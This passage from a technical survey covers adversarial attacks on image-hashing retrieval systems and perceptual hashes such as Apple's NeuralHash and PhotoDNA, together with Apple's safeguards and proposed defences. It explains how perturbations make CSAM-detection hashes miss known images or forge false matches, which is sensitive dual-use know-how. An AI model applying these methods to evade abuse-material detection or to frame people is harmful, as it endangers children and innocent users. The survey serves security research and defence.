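within the budget. Bai and colleagues ran 2,000 steps. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.1 for the first 1,000 and then raised it every 200 steps, to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and finally 1, a schedule taken from HAG. A low $\alpha$ gives stubborn bits a usable slope, but it also keeps rewarding the attack for bits that are already correct. An output of 5 counts as only 0.46, so there is still something to gain by making it 10. With $\alpha = 1$ that bit counts as finished, and the effort goes to bits near zero. The results fit this account. With 48-bit codes, t-MAP rose by less than a point between 500 and 1,000 steps, from 74.5 to 75.0, and then by another seven points by step 2,000.

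### How an attack can beat an honest query

The main test used VGG-11 networks, a budget of about 8 and nine reference pictures drawn from the database. Bai and colleagues perturbed 100 queries and gave each a random target class. These are the t-MAP scores for 48-bit codes:

| Query | ImageNet, 100 classes | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 38.3 |
| Random noise | 1.9 | 38.3 |
| Attack with one reference picture | 62.5 | 81.4 |
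| Attack with the vote of nine | 82.3 | 86.8 |

On ImageNet, the model's mAP for unaltered queries was 67.8, while attacked queries scored 82.3. The two numbers measure different things, since the mAP for unaltered queries includes those that the network hashes badly, such as a photograph of a cat whose code lands among those of dogs. The score for attacked queries doesn't depend on whether the network recognises a new picture. The attacker moves each query's code to the middle of the target class's stored codes, where the ranking is about as accurate as the database allows.

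A later test supports this explanation. In *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched with the anchor code itself instead of a picture. On FLICKR-25K, a set of 25,000 labelled photographs, unmodified queries to a 32-bit model had an mAP of 80.8. The anchor code had a t-MAP of 88.7, and DHTA's perturbed pictures reached 88.4, very close to the limit set by their target code.

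A t-MAP needs to be read alongside the score before the attack, as the NUS-WIDE column shows. On NUS-WIDE, a result counts as correct if it shares any label with the target, so many results for an ordinary query qualify by accident, and the score is 38.3 before any attack. The vote adds 49 points on NUS-WIDE and 81 on ImageNet, although the final scores look similar.

DHTA needs few reference images. With three or more, its t-MAP was higher than the model's mAP at every code length tested. It also worked, though less well, on ten classes absent from the model's training data, with a t-MAP of 55.1 for 48-bit codes. The hashing model evidently places images of the same unseen class near one another. On video search, where a second network combines the frames, the attack again scored higher than unmodified queries.

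### Better target codes

The vote considers only pictures of the target class. A code that is close to all of them may also be close to pictures of other classes, and those will appear in the results too. ProS-GAN, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore trains a small network to turn a label into a "prototype code". The network treats

$$\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top b\right)$$

as the probability that a picture with code $b$ is relevant to the label with code $h$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Since $h^\top b = K - 2D$, this probability is above one half when fewer than half of the bits differ. Training raises it for relevant pictures and lowers it for the others. As in UAA-GAN, a generator trained with a discriminator then perturbs the query in one pass, but this one also takes in the target label.

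On MS-COCO with 32-bit codes, ProS-GAN reached a t-MAP of 71.7, against 63.2 for DHTA. Nearly all of the gain comes from the better code. ProS-GAN's prototype codes scored 71.9 when used directly as queries, and DHTA's anchor codes scored 64.4.

The advantage of ProS-GAN's generator is speed. On FLICKR-25K it took 0.006 seconds per image, while DHTA took ten seconds. DHTA is slow mainly because it runs 2,000 steps. A version with 100 standard PGD steps took 0.27 seconds and was just as successful, though its typical pixel change was about 6 levels instead of 2. ProS-GAN's changes are almost as large, because its loss penalises pixel differences without setting a firm limit. The generator must also be trained before the first attack, and training took ten hours in a later measurement on NUS-WIDE.

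Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, showed that a formula can replace the trained network. They wanted an untargeted attack, so their "pharos code" represents the original query, and the attack moves away from it. With $b_i^{+}$ for the codes of relevant pictures, $b_j^{-}$ for those of irrelevant ones and $w$ for weights based on how many labels a picture shares with the query, the code is

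$$b^\star = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i \sum_j \big(w_i\, b_i^{+} - w_j\, b_j^{-}\big)\right)$$

If all the weights are equal, a bit of the pharos code is plus when plus is more common among the relevant pictures than among the irrelevant ones. This can reverse the result of the plain vote. Suppose 60% of relevant pictures and 90% of irrelevant ones have a plus at some bit. The plain vote gives plus, so an attack that moves away from it would push the query's bit to minus. That would help the relevant pictures rank higher, because 40% of them have a minus at that bit, compared with only 10% of the irrelevant ones. The pharos code has a minus there, so the attack pushes the query's bit to plus. The proof works bit by bit, as it does for the vote.

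The table gives mAP after each attack on AlexNet models with 32-bit codes and a budget of 8. SDHA is a 2021 attack that moves the query away from relevant pictures but ignores irrelevant ones.

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| DHTA with a random target | 32.6 | 26.0 | 19.2 |
| HAG | 24.4 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| SDHA | 19.6 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Pharos code | 15.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

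HAG does much more damage than DHTA here, although the two were about equal on ImageNet. The likely reason is again that these photographs have several labels, so a picture from the target class may also show something from the original query and still count as a relevant result.

The pharos attack took 0.04 seconds per picture and HAG took 0.59, but the pharos code does not explain the difference, because both attacks took the same time when Wang and colleagues gave each 20 PGD steps. With equal steps, the pharos attack lowered mAP by 3 to 9 points more than HAG. The gap was even wider on FLICKR-25K against a model trained to resist attacks, so a defence tested only with HAG can look stronger than it is. However, the pharos attack requires the labels and codes of many other pictures, which HAG does not. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses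 a similar "mainstay code" for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

### Attacking a hidden hashing model

All the attacks on sign-based codes so far had full access to the model. When the ProS-GAN study tested transfer on NUS-WIDE, DHTA's pictures worked on a model with a different code length but had little effect on a different network. Pictures made on a 32-bit AlexNet model raised its t-MAP from 54.5 to 71.9. On a 32-bit VGG-11 model, they raised t-MAP only from 55.7 to 57.0. ProS-GAN's pictures reached 65.9 on the VGG-11 model, so they kept part of their effect.

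Xiao and Wang, in *You See What I Want You to See* (2021), studied the transfer of attacks that plant perturbed pictures in the database. Hamming distance is symmetric, so a perturbed picture that retrieves handbags when used as a query will also appear when somebody searches with one of those handbag pictures. Their engine returns only pictures within 5 bits of the query. They count an attack as successful if the perturbed picture retrieves at least ten pictures from the target class. Their perturbation budget is 32, four times the usual one.

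PGD succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on the attacker's surrogate network, but rarely on any other. The space of possible codes is vast, and most perturbed pictures retrieved nothing because the hidden network had no pictures within 5 bits of their codes. Attacks were more likely to transfer for what Xiao and Wang call vulnerable pairs, in which the original picture and the target are no more than 18 bits apart on the surrogate. After the attack, these pairs were about 16 bits apart on the hidden network on average, compared with 25 for other pairs.

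Xiao and Wang also noticed that perturbations which survive random noise transfer more often. Their attack, noise-induced adversarial generation (NAG), builds this into the search. With $x_t$ for the target picture and $r$ for random noise, it looks for the perturbed picture $x'$ that minimises

$$D(x', x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_r\big[D(x' + r,\, x_t)\big] \leq 5$$

The attacker repeats the search with several noise levels and keeps the picture that tolerates the most noise.

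NAG succeeded for 16.9% of vulnerable pairs and PGD for 11.1%, averaged over 30 combinations of surrogate and hidden network. All the networks were trained with HashNet on ImageNet. For other pairs, NAG succeeded 1.8% of the time and PGD about 0.5%. One surrogate, ResNet-152, accounts for half of the 1.8%. A low rate may still be enough for a spammer who can upload thousands of pictures, but someone who wants to promote one particular picture would usually fail.

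Perturbations may transfer more easily between models trained with CSQ, which chooses a central code for each class before training. In *Once and for All* (2024), Tang, Ye and colleagues compared four CSQ models of the same faces and found that their overall centres were almost the same. They used this to make one untargeted perturbation that hides many people's photographs from face search. If the same bit separates the same people in every model, a perturbation that flips it on the surrogate is more likely to flip it in other models.

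### Attacks that use diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, use one to rebuild a photograph with a different hash code. They first add noise to the original picture. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner version. The attack shifts the mean to

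$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\, g - \sqrt{\Sigma}\; r$$

The gradient $g$ moves the picture towards the target's hash code and content, with strength $s$. Subtracting $r$, the difference from the original photograph, keeps the picture recognisable. The attack alternates with denoising, which tends to remove fragile perturbations. Huang and Shen found that JPEG compression made the finished pictures only slightly less effective as attacks.

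*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) alters the compressed version of a picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses internally. A multimodal language model first describes the target picture. A small network, trained to match descriptions with the hash codes of their pictures, turns this description into a target code. The attack then adjusts the compressed picture over 30 steps and decodes it. In one test, removing the small network cut t-MAP from 82.1 to 22.2. DiffHash took 20 seconds per picture and HUANG took 30, compared with 0.04 seconds for the pharos attack.

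Both papers present their methods as strong black-box attacks, and the table compares their results with the ProS-GAN transfer test. All scores are t-MAP. The first two rows are for 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE.

| Tests by | Hidden model | No attack | DHTA | ProS-GAN | HUANG | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ProS-GAN) | VGG-11, attacked from AlexNet | 55.7 | 57.0 | 65.9 | – | – |
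| Huang and Shen | Network not named | 46.4 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 63.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues (DiffHash) | VGG-16, attacked from ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 61.1 |

DHTA adds 1 to 4 points in every row, so its failure to transfer is well established. ProS-GAN adds 10 points in its own study, 2.5 in the second and 38.5 in the third. This 36-point spread comes from the test settings and is three times the gap between DiffHash and HUANG in the last row. Liu and colleagues' ranking may be right for their setting, but DiffHash's lead could easily be larger or smaller in another.

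The models in the first two rows learned their codes from pairs of pictures with DPSH, while those in the last row used CSQ, whose shared class centres may help attacks transfer. Huang and Shen call their attack black-box, but it takes gradients through a hashing model, and they do not name a surrogate. If those gradients came from the attacked model, the 63.5 is a white-box result. The DiffHash paper does not name the dataset for its transfer test. Unattacked scores in that test are between 7 and 9, while those in the paper's other tests are never under 17. Both studies give a budget of 8, but neither published algorithm has a step that clips the pixels to it.

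A further test applied DiffHash to 32-bit ResNet-50 models trained with three other hashing methods. The attack raised t-MAP by 23 to 43 points on MS-COCO but by only 2 to 7 on NUS-WIDE, where unaltered queries already scored 54 to 65. The t-MAP after the attack was 52 to 60 on MS-COCO and 61 to 67 on NUS-WIDE, so comparing the attack's effect on the two datasets also requires the unattacked scores.

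## NeuralHash and the matching of known images

Some services use short codes to recognise copies of particular pictures rather than to rank similar ones. A perceptual hash is a code that should stay the same, or nearly the same, when somebody resizes, compresses or lightly edits a picture. The service computes this code for each upload and checks it against a list of codes for known pictures, such as pirated photographs or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

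The best-known learned hash of this kind is NeuralHash, which Apple announced in August 2021. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a plan for the customer's device to compare each photo's code with an encrypted list of codes from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and similar organisations before uploading the photo to iCloud Photos. Running the check on the device kept most photos hidden from Apple, but it also gave attackers a copy of the network.

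### From 128 numbers to 96 bits

NeuralHash has two stages, which Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, examined on a copy of the model from a Mac. A small convolutional network first turns the picture, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, into a descriptor of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give a picture and its edited copies similar descriptors. The second stage cuts the descriptor space with 96 fixed planes through the origin. Each plane contributes one bit, which records the side of the plane on which the descriptor $z$ lies:

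$$b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_i^\top z > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction perpendicular to plane $i$. A randomly chosen plane separates two descriptors at an angle of $\theta$ degrees with probability $\theta/180$. The chance that all 96 bits agree is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{96}$$

| Angle between descriptors | Bits that differ, on average | Chance of identical codes |
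|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5° | 2.7 | 7% |
| 10° | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| 90° | 48 | about 1 in 10²⁹ |

In the circle example from the first section, picture A was 10 degrees from the query and ranked first. A system that requires identical codes would almost certainly miss it. A ranking always puts some picture first, so a few flipped bits matter only if they move another picture ahead. A list check compares the query's code with each listed code separately and may find no match. Hiding a picture should be much easier than forging a match, because a single flipped bit breaks a true match, while a false match requires all 96 bits to agree.

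Caudill (2021) explains that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older perceptual hash, gives altered copies of an image similar codes, while NeuralHash is meant to give them the same code. Identical codes simplify Apple's cryptographic check, in which Apple learns about matches and nothing else. Educated Guesswork points out that different devices round their calculations differently and can compute slightly different codes for the same photo, which is a problem for exact matching.

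### Forged matches, broken matches and leaks

Struppek and colleagues had the complete model, so they could use gradients much as the attacks on binary codes do. To test forged matches, they replaced the secret list with the codes of 20,580 dog photographs. They then altered 10,000 unrelated photographs, aiming each at the dog code closest to its own, and 90.8% ended up with the same code as a dog picture. The average SSIM was 0.96, and the changes often appeared as faint patches of colour. Forging a match with one particular listed picture would probably be harder. If the codes were random, a particular code would typically differ from the photograph's in about 48 bits, but the closest of 20,580 would differ in only about 29.

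Breaking a match was easier. The attack changed the codes of all 10,000 photographs, with an average SSIM of 0.9999. When Struppek and colleagues limited it to a few pixels, it still succeeded for 98.2% of photographs, changing 21.5 pixels on average. A system could treat codes that differ by a few bits as a match, but this would not stop an attacker who has the model. The attack could also flip more than half the bits in every photograph's code, with an average SSIM of 0.96.

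Ordinary edits also change the code. Apple said in its announcement that a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy has the same code as the original. On 1.28 million photographs, Struppek and colleagues found that moderate JPEG compression changed an average of about 2% of the code's 96 bits, or about two bits. Rotating the image by one degree changed more than 5%, and mirroring it changed 29%. These averages don't show how many photographs kept the same code. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported that early tests had found NeuralHash tolerant of resizing and compression but not of cropping or rotation.

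Third, Struppek and colleagues tested privacy by training a classifier to guess what a photograph shows from its 96-bit code alone. With 1,000 possible classes, its first guess was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. For pictures of websites, it was right 52% of the time. A single code therefore reveals little about most photographs, but thousands of codes from one person could give a rough idea of what they photograph.

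### Apple's safeguards

When the first forged match appeared online in August 2021, Apple replied that the extracted version of NeuralHash was not the one it would use to detect CSAM, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). This is a weak defence, because any version that runs on customers' devices could be extracted in the same way.

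Apple (2021) gave the stronger reply in a security review published the same month. Apple would learn nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30 of them. Its servers would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos with a second, independent perceptual hash. Finally, human reviewers would look at these copies before Apple closed an account or reported anyone.

The threshold guards against accidental matches. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. The threshold meets that target if errors are independent. A library of five million photos would then contain five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about one in 35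 trillion. But errors in one library may not be independent, because if one photo of a child matches by accident, near-identical photos taken seconds later may match too.

An attacker who wants to frame an innocent person only has to forge more pictures to meet the threshold. The second hash is a better obstacle because the attacker cannot compute its gradients. The targeted attacks in earlier sections rarely worked on networks that the attacker did not have, so a picture forged for NeuralHash would probably fail the second check, though Apple gave no measurements of this. If a forged picture did pass, a reviewer would see a harmless photograph. Together, these safeguards are a convincing defense against framing, although many forged pictures could still waste reviewers' time.

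Struppek and colleagues also worried that a government could add political images to the list. Apple planned to include only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied independently, and said it would refuse requests to report anything except CSAM. That protection depends on institutions and on Apple keeping its word, and better hashing would not remove the need for it.

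All three safeguards only discard suspected matches, so they do not help when an attack makes NeuralHash miss a match. Requiring a second hash to agree even adds another chance to miss a true copy. The leak of image content is less serious in Apple's design than in a service that stores unencrypted codes, because Apple could not decrypt the codes of an account below the threshold.

### Accidental matches and hand-designed hashes

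If NeuralHash's 96-bit codes were random, it would take about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion, before two matched by accident. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found the first accidental match between different faces after about 70,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. They found no false matches in an equally large collection of pictures without people.

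Portraits resemble one another, so their descriptors cluster in part of the space, and many planes put most of them on the same side. In a sample of the portraits, 30 of the 96 bits each had the same value in more than 65% of the images. Many bits were also correlated. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that NeuralHash produces as many accidental matches on these faces as a random code of about 31 bits would.

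They ran the same test on PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. PhotoDNA uses hand-designed image processing instead of a neural network. Its codes have 1,152 bits, and two pictures match if the distance between their codes is below a threshold. Microsoft has not published its threshold, so the table shows two that earlier research recommended.

| Hash and matching rule | False matches between portraits | Similar pairs missed |
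|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

At the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA does better than NeuralHash on both measures. The extra length of PhotoDNA's hash helps less than expected, because on these portraits the hash behaves like a random code of only 34 bits.

The miss rates may overstate how often NeuralHash misses real copies, because the pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected to match include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which NeuralHash was not designed to match. The false-match results are also hard to apply to CSAM, because CelebA consists mostly of similar frontal portraits. If a list held a million codes of such portraits, about one new portrait in 1,700 would match by accident, far more than Apple's worst-case assumption of one in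 a million. Apple's own test on varied photographs found only three false matches in 100 million. Nobody outside the companies and child protection organisations has been able to test the real list. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results.

Hand-designed hashes also have known weaknesses. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA withstands lossy compression but has limited robustness to cropping. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite earlier work that found similar but less severe problems with false matches in PDQ, an open-source hash that Facebook released in 2019. A more favourable 2024 comparison of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, reports that they resist deliberate attacks under some conditions.

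Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) conclude in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that there are serious doubts about using PhotoDNA to detect illegal content on a large scale. According to CyberInsider, they reconstructed its secret design and showed that attackers can evade it, cause false matches and partly recover what a picture shows. NeuralHash has the same three weaknesses, so using hand-designed processing instead of a neural network does not remove them, and neither does keeping the design secret.

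### Looser matching and stronger hashes

Much of NeuralHash's difficulty matching copies with ordinary edits comes from requiring identical codes. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) accepted sufficiently similar codes instead. NeuralHash then missed 0.0% of edited copies and matched no unrelated pictures in their tests. White-box attacks still evaded it every time, and black-box attacks 35% of the time, averaged over three perturbation budgets.

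Networks that use the same kind of rule can also differ in robustness. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compared NeuralHash with a newer learned hash, DinoHash, across all possible thresholds on a million generated images, and found DinoHash significantly more robust to ordinary edits. However, every white-box attack tested by Sun and colleagues succeeded against DinoHash.

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield, which leaves the network unchanged. To compare two pictures, it repeatedly adds random noise to both, checks each time whether they match, and takes a majority vote. It also makes small changes to the original picture before publication, so that later copies are harder to push past the matching threshold. On NeuralHash, the two measures together cut white-box evasion from 100% to 20.6% and black-box evasion from 35.2% to 4.4%. However, the share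 of ordinary edited copies DualShield missed rose from zero to 7.7%.

A photographer or news agency could use both measures, but the second is useless for illegal images already in circulation. Across eight hashes, voting alone reduced average white-box evasion from 98.6% to 43.8%, while both measures together reduced it to 11.8%. The changes to the original can also be visible. For DinoHash, they lowered the image's SSIM to 0.70, about as much as the PIRE attack described earlier.

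DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee that changes with a total length of up to about 0.3 cannot break a match, where length is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The attacks in the tests had budgets of 40 to 180, which the guarantee does not cover, so the evidence against them is only experimental. A guarantee is also useless if the hash cannot tell pictures apart. One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, was trained to make such guarantees possible. With DualShield, no attack evaded it, but it also matched 100% of unrelated pairs.

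In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guide the search for attack programs.

### What became of the plan

Apple postponed the system after criticism in 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remained on Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed its purpose. Apple updated the model around the end of 2023 without explanation. The new version produced as many false matches as the old one on ordinary portraits and more on blurred ones.

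Apple has since faced lawsuits for not scanning. In July 2026 a US federal judge dismissed a $32.8 billion class action over CSAM in iCloud, ruling that a 1996 law shields the company from liability (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). The judge said that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*). That month, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reported that West Virginia's suit against Apple over such material would stay in the state's courts.

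## Attacks on live search engines with only the result list

Researchers could extract NeuralHash because Apple had put it on customers' devices. A commercial search engine keeps its network on its own servers and returns only a list of pictures, usually without similarity scores and often cut off after 50 or 100 results. An attacker cannot compute gradients from such a list, but can alter the query, search again and compare the two lists. An attacker can also collect many lists and train a surrogate model that ranks pictures similarly.

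Comparing the engine's result lists before and after a small change to the query image often reveals nothing, because most such changes leave the ranking the same. Perturbations made on a surrogate model often transfer poorly to the engine. An attacker can combine the two methods by taking a perturbation direction from the surrogate and using the engine's result lists to correct it.

### Scoring a list that has no scores

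Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, developed an untargeted attack that works this way. (They are a different team from the one that made the universal perturbations.) The attacker records the top $K$ results for the original query and wants none of them in the top $K$ for the altered one. Checking only for complete success would give the same "no" until the very end. Counting how many of the original pictures remain is more informative, and QAIR goes further by weighting them by rank. The picture in place $i$ has the weight

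$$\omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i} - 1}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} \big(2^{K-m} - 1\big)}$$

For $K = 4$ the numerators are 7, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 11, so the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. If the picture that was in place $i$ is now in place $j$, it adds $\omega_i\,\omega_j$ to the loss. If it has left the top $K$, it adds nothing. Before the attack every picture is in its own place, and the loss is

$$\frac{7^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 0^2}{11^2} = \frac{59}{121} \approx 0.49$$

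The table shows the loss for some other lists, with the original results numbered 1 to 4.

| New top four | Original pictures left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 59/121 = 0.488 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 6/121 = 0.050 |
| 1, new, new, new | 1 | 49/121 = 0.405 |
| new, 1, new, new | 1 | 21/121 = 0.174 |
| new, new, 3, new | 1 | 1/121 = 0.008 |
| new, new, new, new | 0 | 0 |

A plain count is the same for the three lists that keep one original picture, but the weighted loss falls as the best match slips down the list, so the attacker sees progress earlier. However, the weights fall steeply with rank. With $K = 16$, the first picture has half of all the weight and the tenth has about a thousandth, so the loss mostly reflects the top few results. Last place has no weight, so the loss can reach zero while an original picture is still in that position.

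### Training a surrogate on the engine's lists

In their study of universal perturbations, Li and colleagues had already used result lists to imitate an engine, a method they called rank distillation. They assumed the attacker knows the engine's architecture but not its trained weights. The attacker divides each long ranking into bins, takes one picture at random from every bin, and trains a surrogate model to rank pictures from earlier bins ahead of those from later ones. This teaches the surrogate the rough order of the whole list. A second round of training, with smaller adjustments, uses only the top results.

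On AlexNet with generalised-mean pooling, a universal pattern made on the distilled surrogate cut the retrieval score by 39.7%, compared with 33.0% for a pattern made on an AlexNet trained only to classify photographs. On VGG-16, the corresponding figures were 44.7% and 28.9%. On both networks, the distilled surrogate gave about 70% of the reduction achieved with full access to the model. Much of this effect depends on knowing the model's architecture, because universal patterns transfer poorly between backbones.

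QAIR does not assume that the attacker knows the architecture or has any of the engine's pictures. The attacker submits one arbitrary picture, receives 1,000 results and picks ten of them at even intervals, which gives more variety than the top ten would. Those ten become the next queries, and each supplies ten more. After three rounds of this the attacker has made

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

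searches. Every list yields triplets of a query, a picture that ranks higher and one that ranks lower. These take the place of human labels, and the attacker trains a ResNet-50 on them with the triplet loss.

The attacker can then reuse the surrogate for every later attack. The 1,111 searches add about one search per picture if the attacker targets 1,000 pictures, but someone who wants to hide a single photograph still has to run all of them. The method also needs long result lists, because an engine that shows only 50 results reveals far less about the order of pictures that are only loosely similar.

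### Correcting the surrogate's direction

At each step QAIR first runs a short white-box attack on the surrogate. With $s(x)$ for the surrogate's descriptor and $x_1, \dots, x_K$ for the original results, this attack tries to increase

$$\Big\lVert s(\tilde{x}) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \omega_i\, s(x_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

This loss pushes the perturbed query $\tilde{x}$ away from a weighted average of its own top results rather than from the original query, so it normally has a usable gradient from the start. Accumulating the gradients over a few rounds gives a direction $u$ that specifies how to change every pixel.

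The attacker then tests that direction on the real engine, by searching once with the current picture and once with a copy shifted by $\sigma u$. If $L$ is the weighted overlap from the previous page of results, the estimated gradient and the update are

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\tilde{x} + \sigma u) - L(\tilde{x})}{\sigma}\, u, \qquad \tilde{x} \leftarrow \Pi\big(\tilde{x} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g})\big)$$

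(The published algorithm has a plus sign in the update, which would raise the loss and is presumably a mistake.) Because there is only one direction, the two lists determine only whether the picture moves along it, moves the opposite way or stays where it is. When a step leaves the loss unchanged, QAIR doubles $\sigma$ so that the next test is more likely to change the list.

Without a surrogate, the attacker would have to test random directions. With about 150,000 pixel values to change, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the useful one (the cosine is typically about 0.003), so the attacker would usually learn very little from testing it on the engine.

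### How many searches QAIR needs

Li and colleagues tested QAIR on three collections: CUB-200 (photographs of birds), Stanford Online Products, and In-Shop (pictures of clothing). The attack could make up to 200 searches per picture and change each pixel value by at most about 13 levels out of 255. It succeeded if none of the original top 16 results remained. They compared it with decision-based attacks, which were designed for classifiers that return only a label, and allowed these up to 10,000 searches. The table gives the success rate and the average number of searches, including failed attempts.

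| Attack | CUB-200 | Stanford Online Products | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptAttack | 4%, 9,708 | 29%, 7,931 | 95%, 3,017 |
| Sign-Opt | 0%, 8,833 | 37%, 6,746 | 49%, 5,564 |
| HopSkipJump | 0%, 10,000 | 42%, 5,888 | 47%, 5,379 |
| QAIR | 69%, 93 | 90%, 35 | 92%, 35 |

QAIR needs far fewer searches, even counting the 1,111 for the surrogate. A decision-based attack starts with an unrelated picture, for which the results are already wrong, and gradually makes it look more like the query while keeping the results wrong. After 10,000 searches, these attacks had damaged the bird results slightly more than QAIR had, with a Recall@1 of 8% to 13% compared with QAIR's 16%. Their success rates were still lower than QAIR's because their changes exceeded the pixel budget. On In-Shop, OptAttack shrank its changes enough to succeed slightly more often than QAIR.

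The study also measured how much each part of QAIR contributes:

| Direction | Loss | CUB-200 | Stanford Online Products | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Count | 1% | 48% | 31% |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | Count | 32% | 81% | 78% |
| Surrogate trained on result lists | Count | 37% | 84% | 84% |
| Surrogate trained on result lists | Weighted | 69% | 90% | 92% |

Most of the improvement on the two shopping collections came from having any surrogate at all. A freely available ImageNet classifier did nearly as well as the surrogate trained on the engine's lists, so the 1,111 extra searches added only two to six percentage points. The weighted loss helped most on the bird images, adding 32 points.

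On CUB-200, feedback from the engine improved attacks only modestly. The best attack that relied on transfer alone cut Recall@1 from 61% to 20%, and QAIR, which also used feedback, cut it to 16%. Allowing 1,000 searches instead of 200 raised QAIR's success rate only from 69% to 73%. Li and colleagues attribute this small gain to the surrogate, because more searches cannot help much if it keeps supplying poor directions.

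The success rate also overstates how often the relevant pictures disappeared. After the attack on CUB-200, 56% of queries still had at least one bird of the right species in the top 16. Failed attacks account for at most 31 of those 56 percentage points, so in at least a quarter of all attempts, QAIR replaced the whole top 16 and the new results still included a correct picture. Each species has about 60 pictures in this collection, so many others can replace the ones the attack removed. On Stanford Online Products, where each product has only a few pictures, the problem nearly disappears.

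### Rearranging the top results

An attacker can also leave the right products on the page and change only their order. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how someone might profit from this by setting up a website with pictures of a popular product, perturbed so that a search with them lists two rival products first. A shopper who searches with one of these pictures sees three plausible results and has no reason to be suspicious. Because clicks fall quickly with position, a small change in order can move sales from one seller to another.

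The attacker chooses $k$ products and the order in which they should appear. With $c_{(1)}$ for the product that should come first, the altered query $\tilde{q}$ has to satisfy a chain of inequalities:

$$d(\tilde{q}, c_{(1)}) < d(\tilde{q}, c_{(2)}) < \dots < d(\tilde{q}, c_{(k)})$$

An attacker with full access can turn every pair in the chain into a hinge term, as in the candidate attacks described earlier:

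$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\ d(\tilde{q}, c_{(i)}) - d(\tilde{q}, c_{(j)})\big)$$

The number of terms grows from ten for five products to 300 for 25. A separate term keeps the chosen products near the top of the list, because putting them in the right order is useless if they appear on page 40.

Some orders are geometrically impossible. If three descriptors lie on a straight line, the middle one is never the farthest from the query, wherever the query is, which rules out two of the six possible orders. On a circle, an order that puts the middle picture last can occur, but only for a narrow range of queries. With pictures A, B and C at 10, 30 and 80 degrees, the order A, C, B occurs only when the query is between 225 and 235 degrees. All three pictures are then at least 135 degrees away, and almost anything else in the database would rank ahead of them.

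In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few descriptors rarely lie on one line, and some point produces almost any order of them. The practical limit is how far away that point is. Zhou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on Stanford Online Products with full access and a budget of 4. Without the second term, the attack ordered about 97% of the pairs among five products correctly, but the products fell to around the thousandth place on average. With a strong second term, the products stayed at about sixth place on average, and 72% of the pairs were in the right order. An unaltered query gets 50% right on average because the test chose the target orders at random.

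### A correlation that works on a short list

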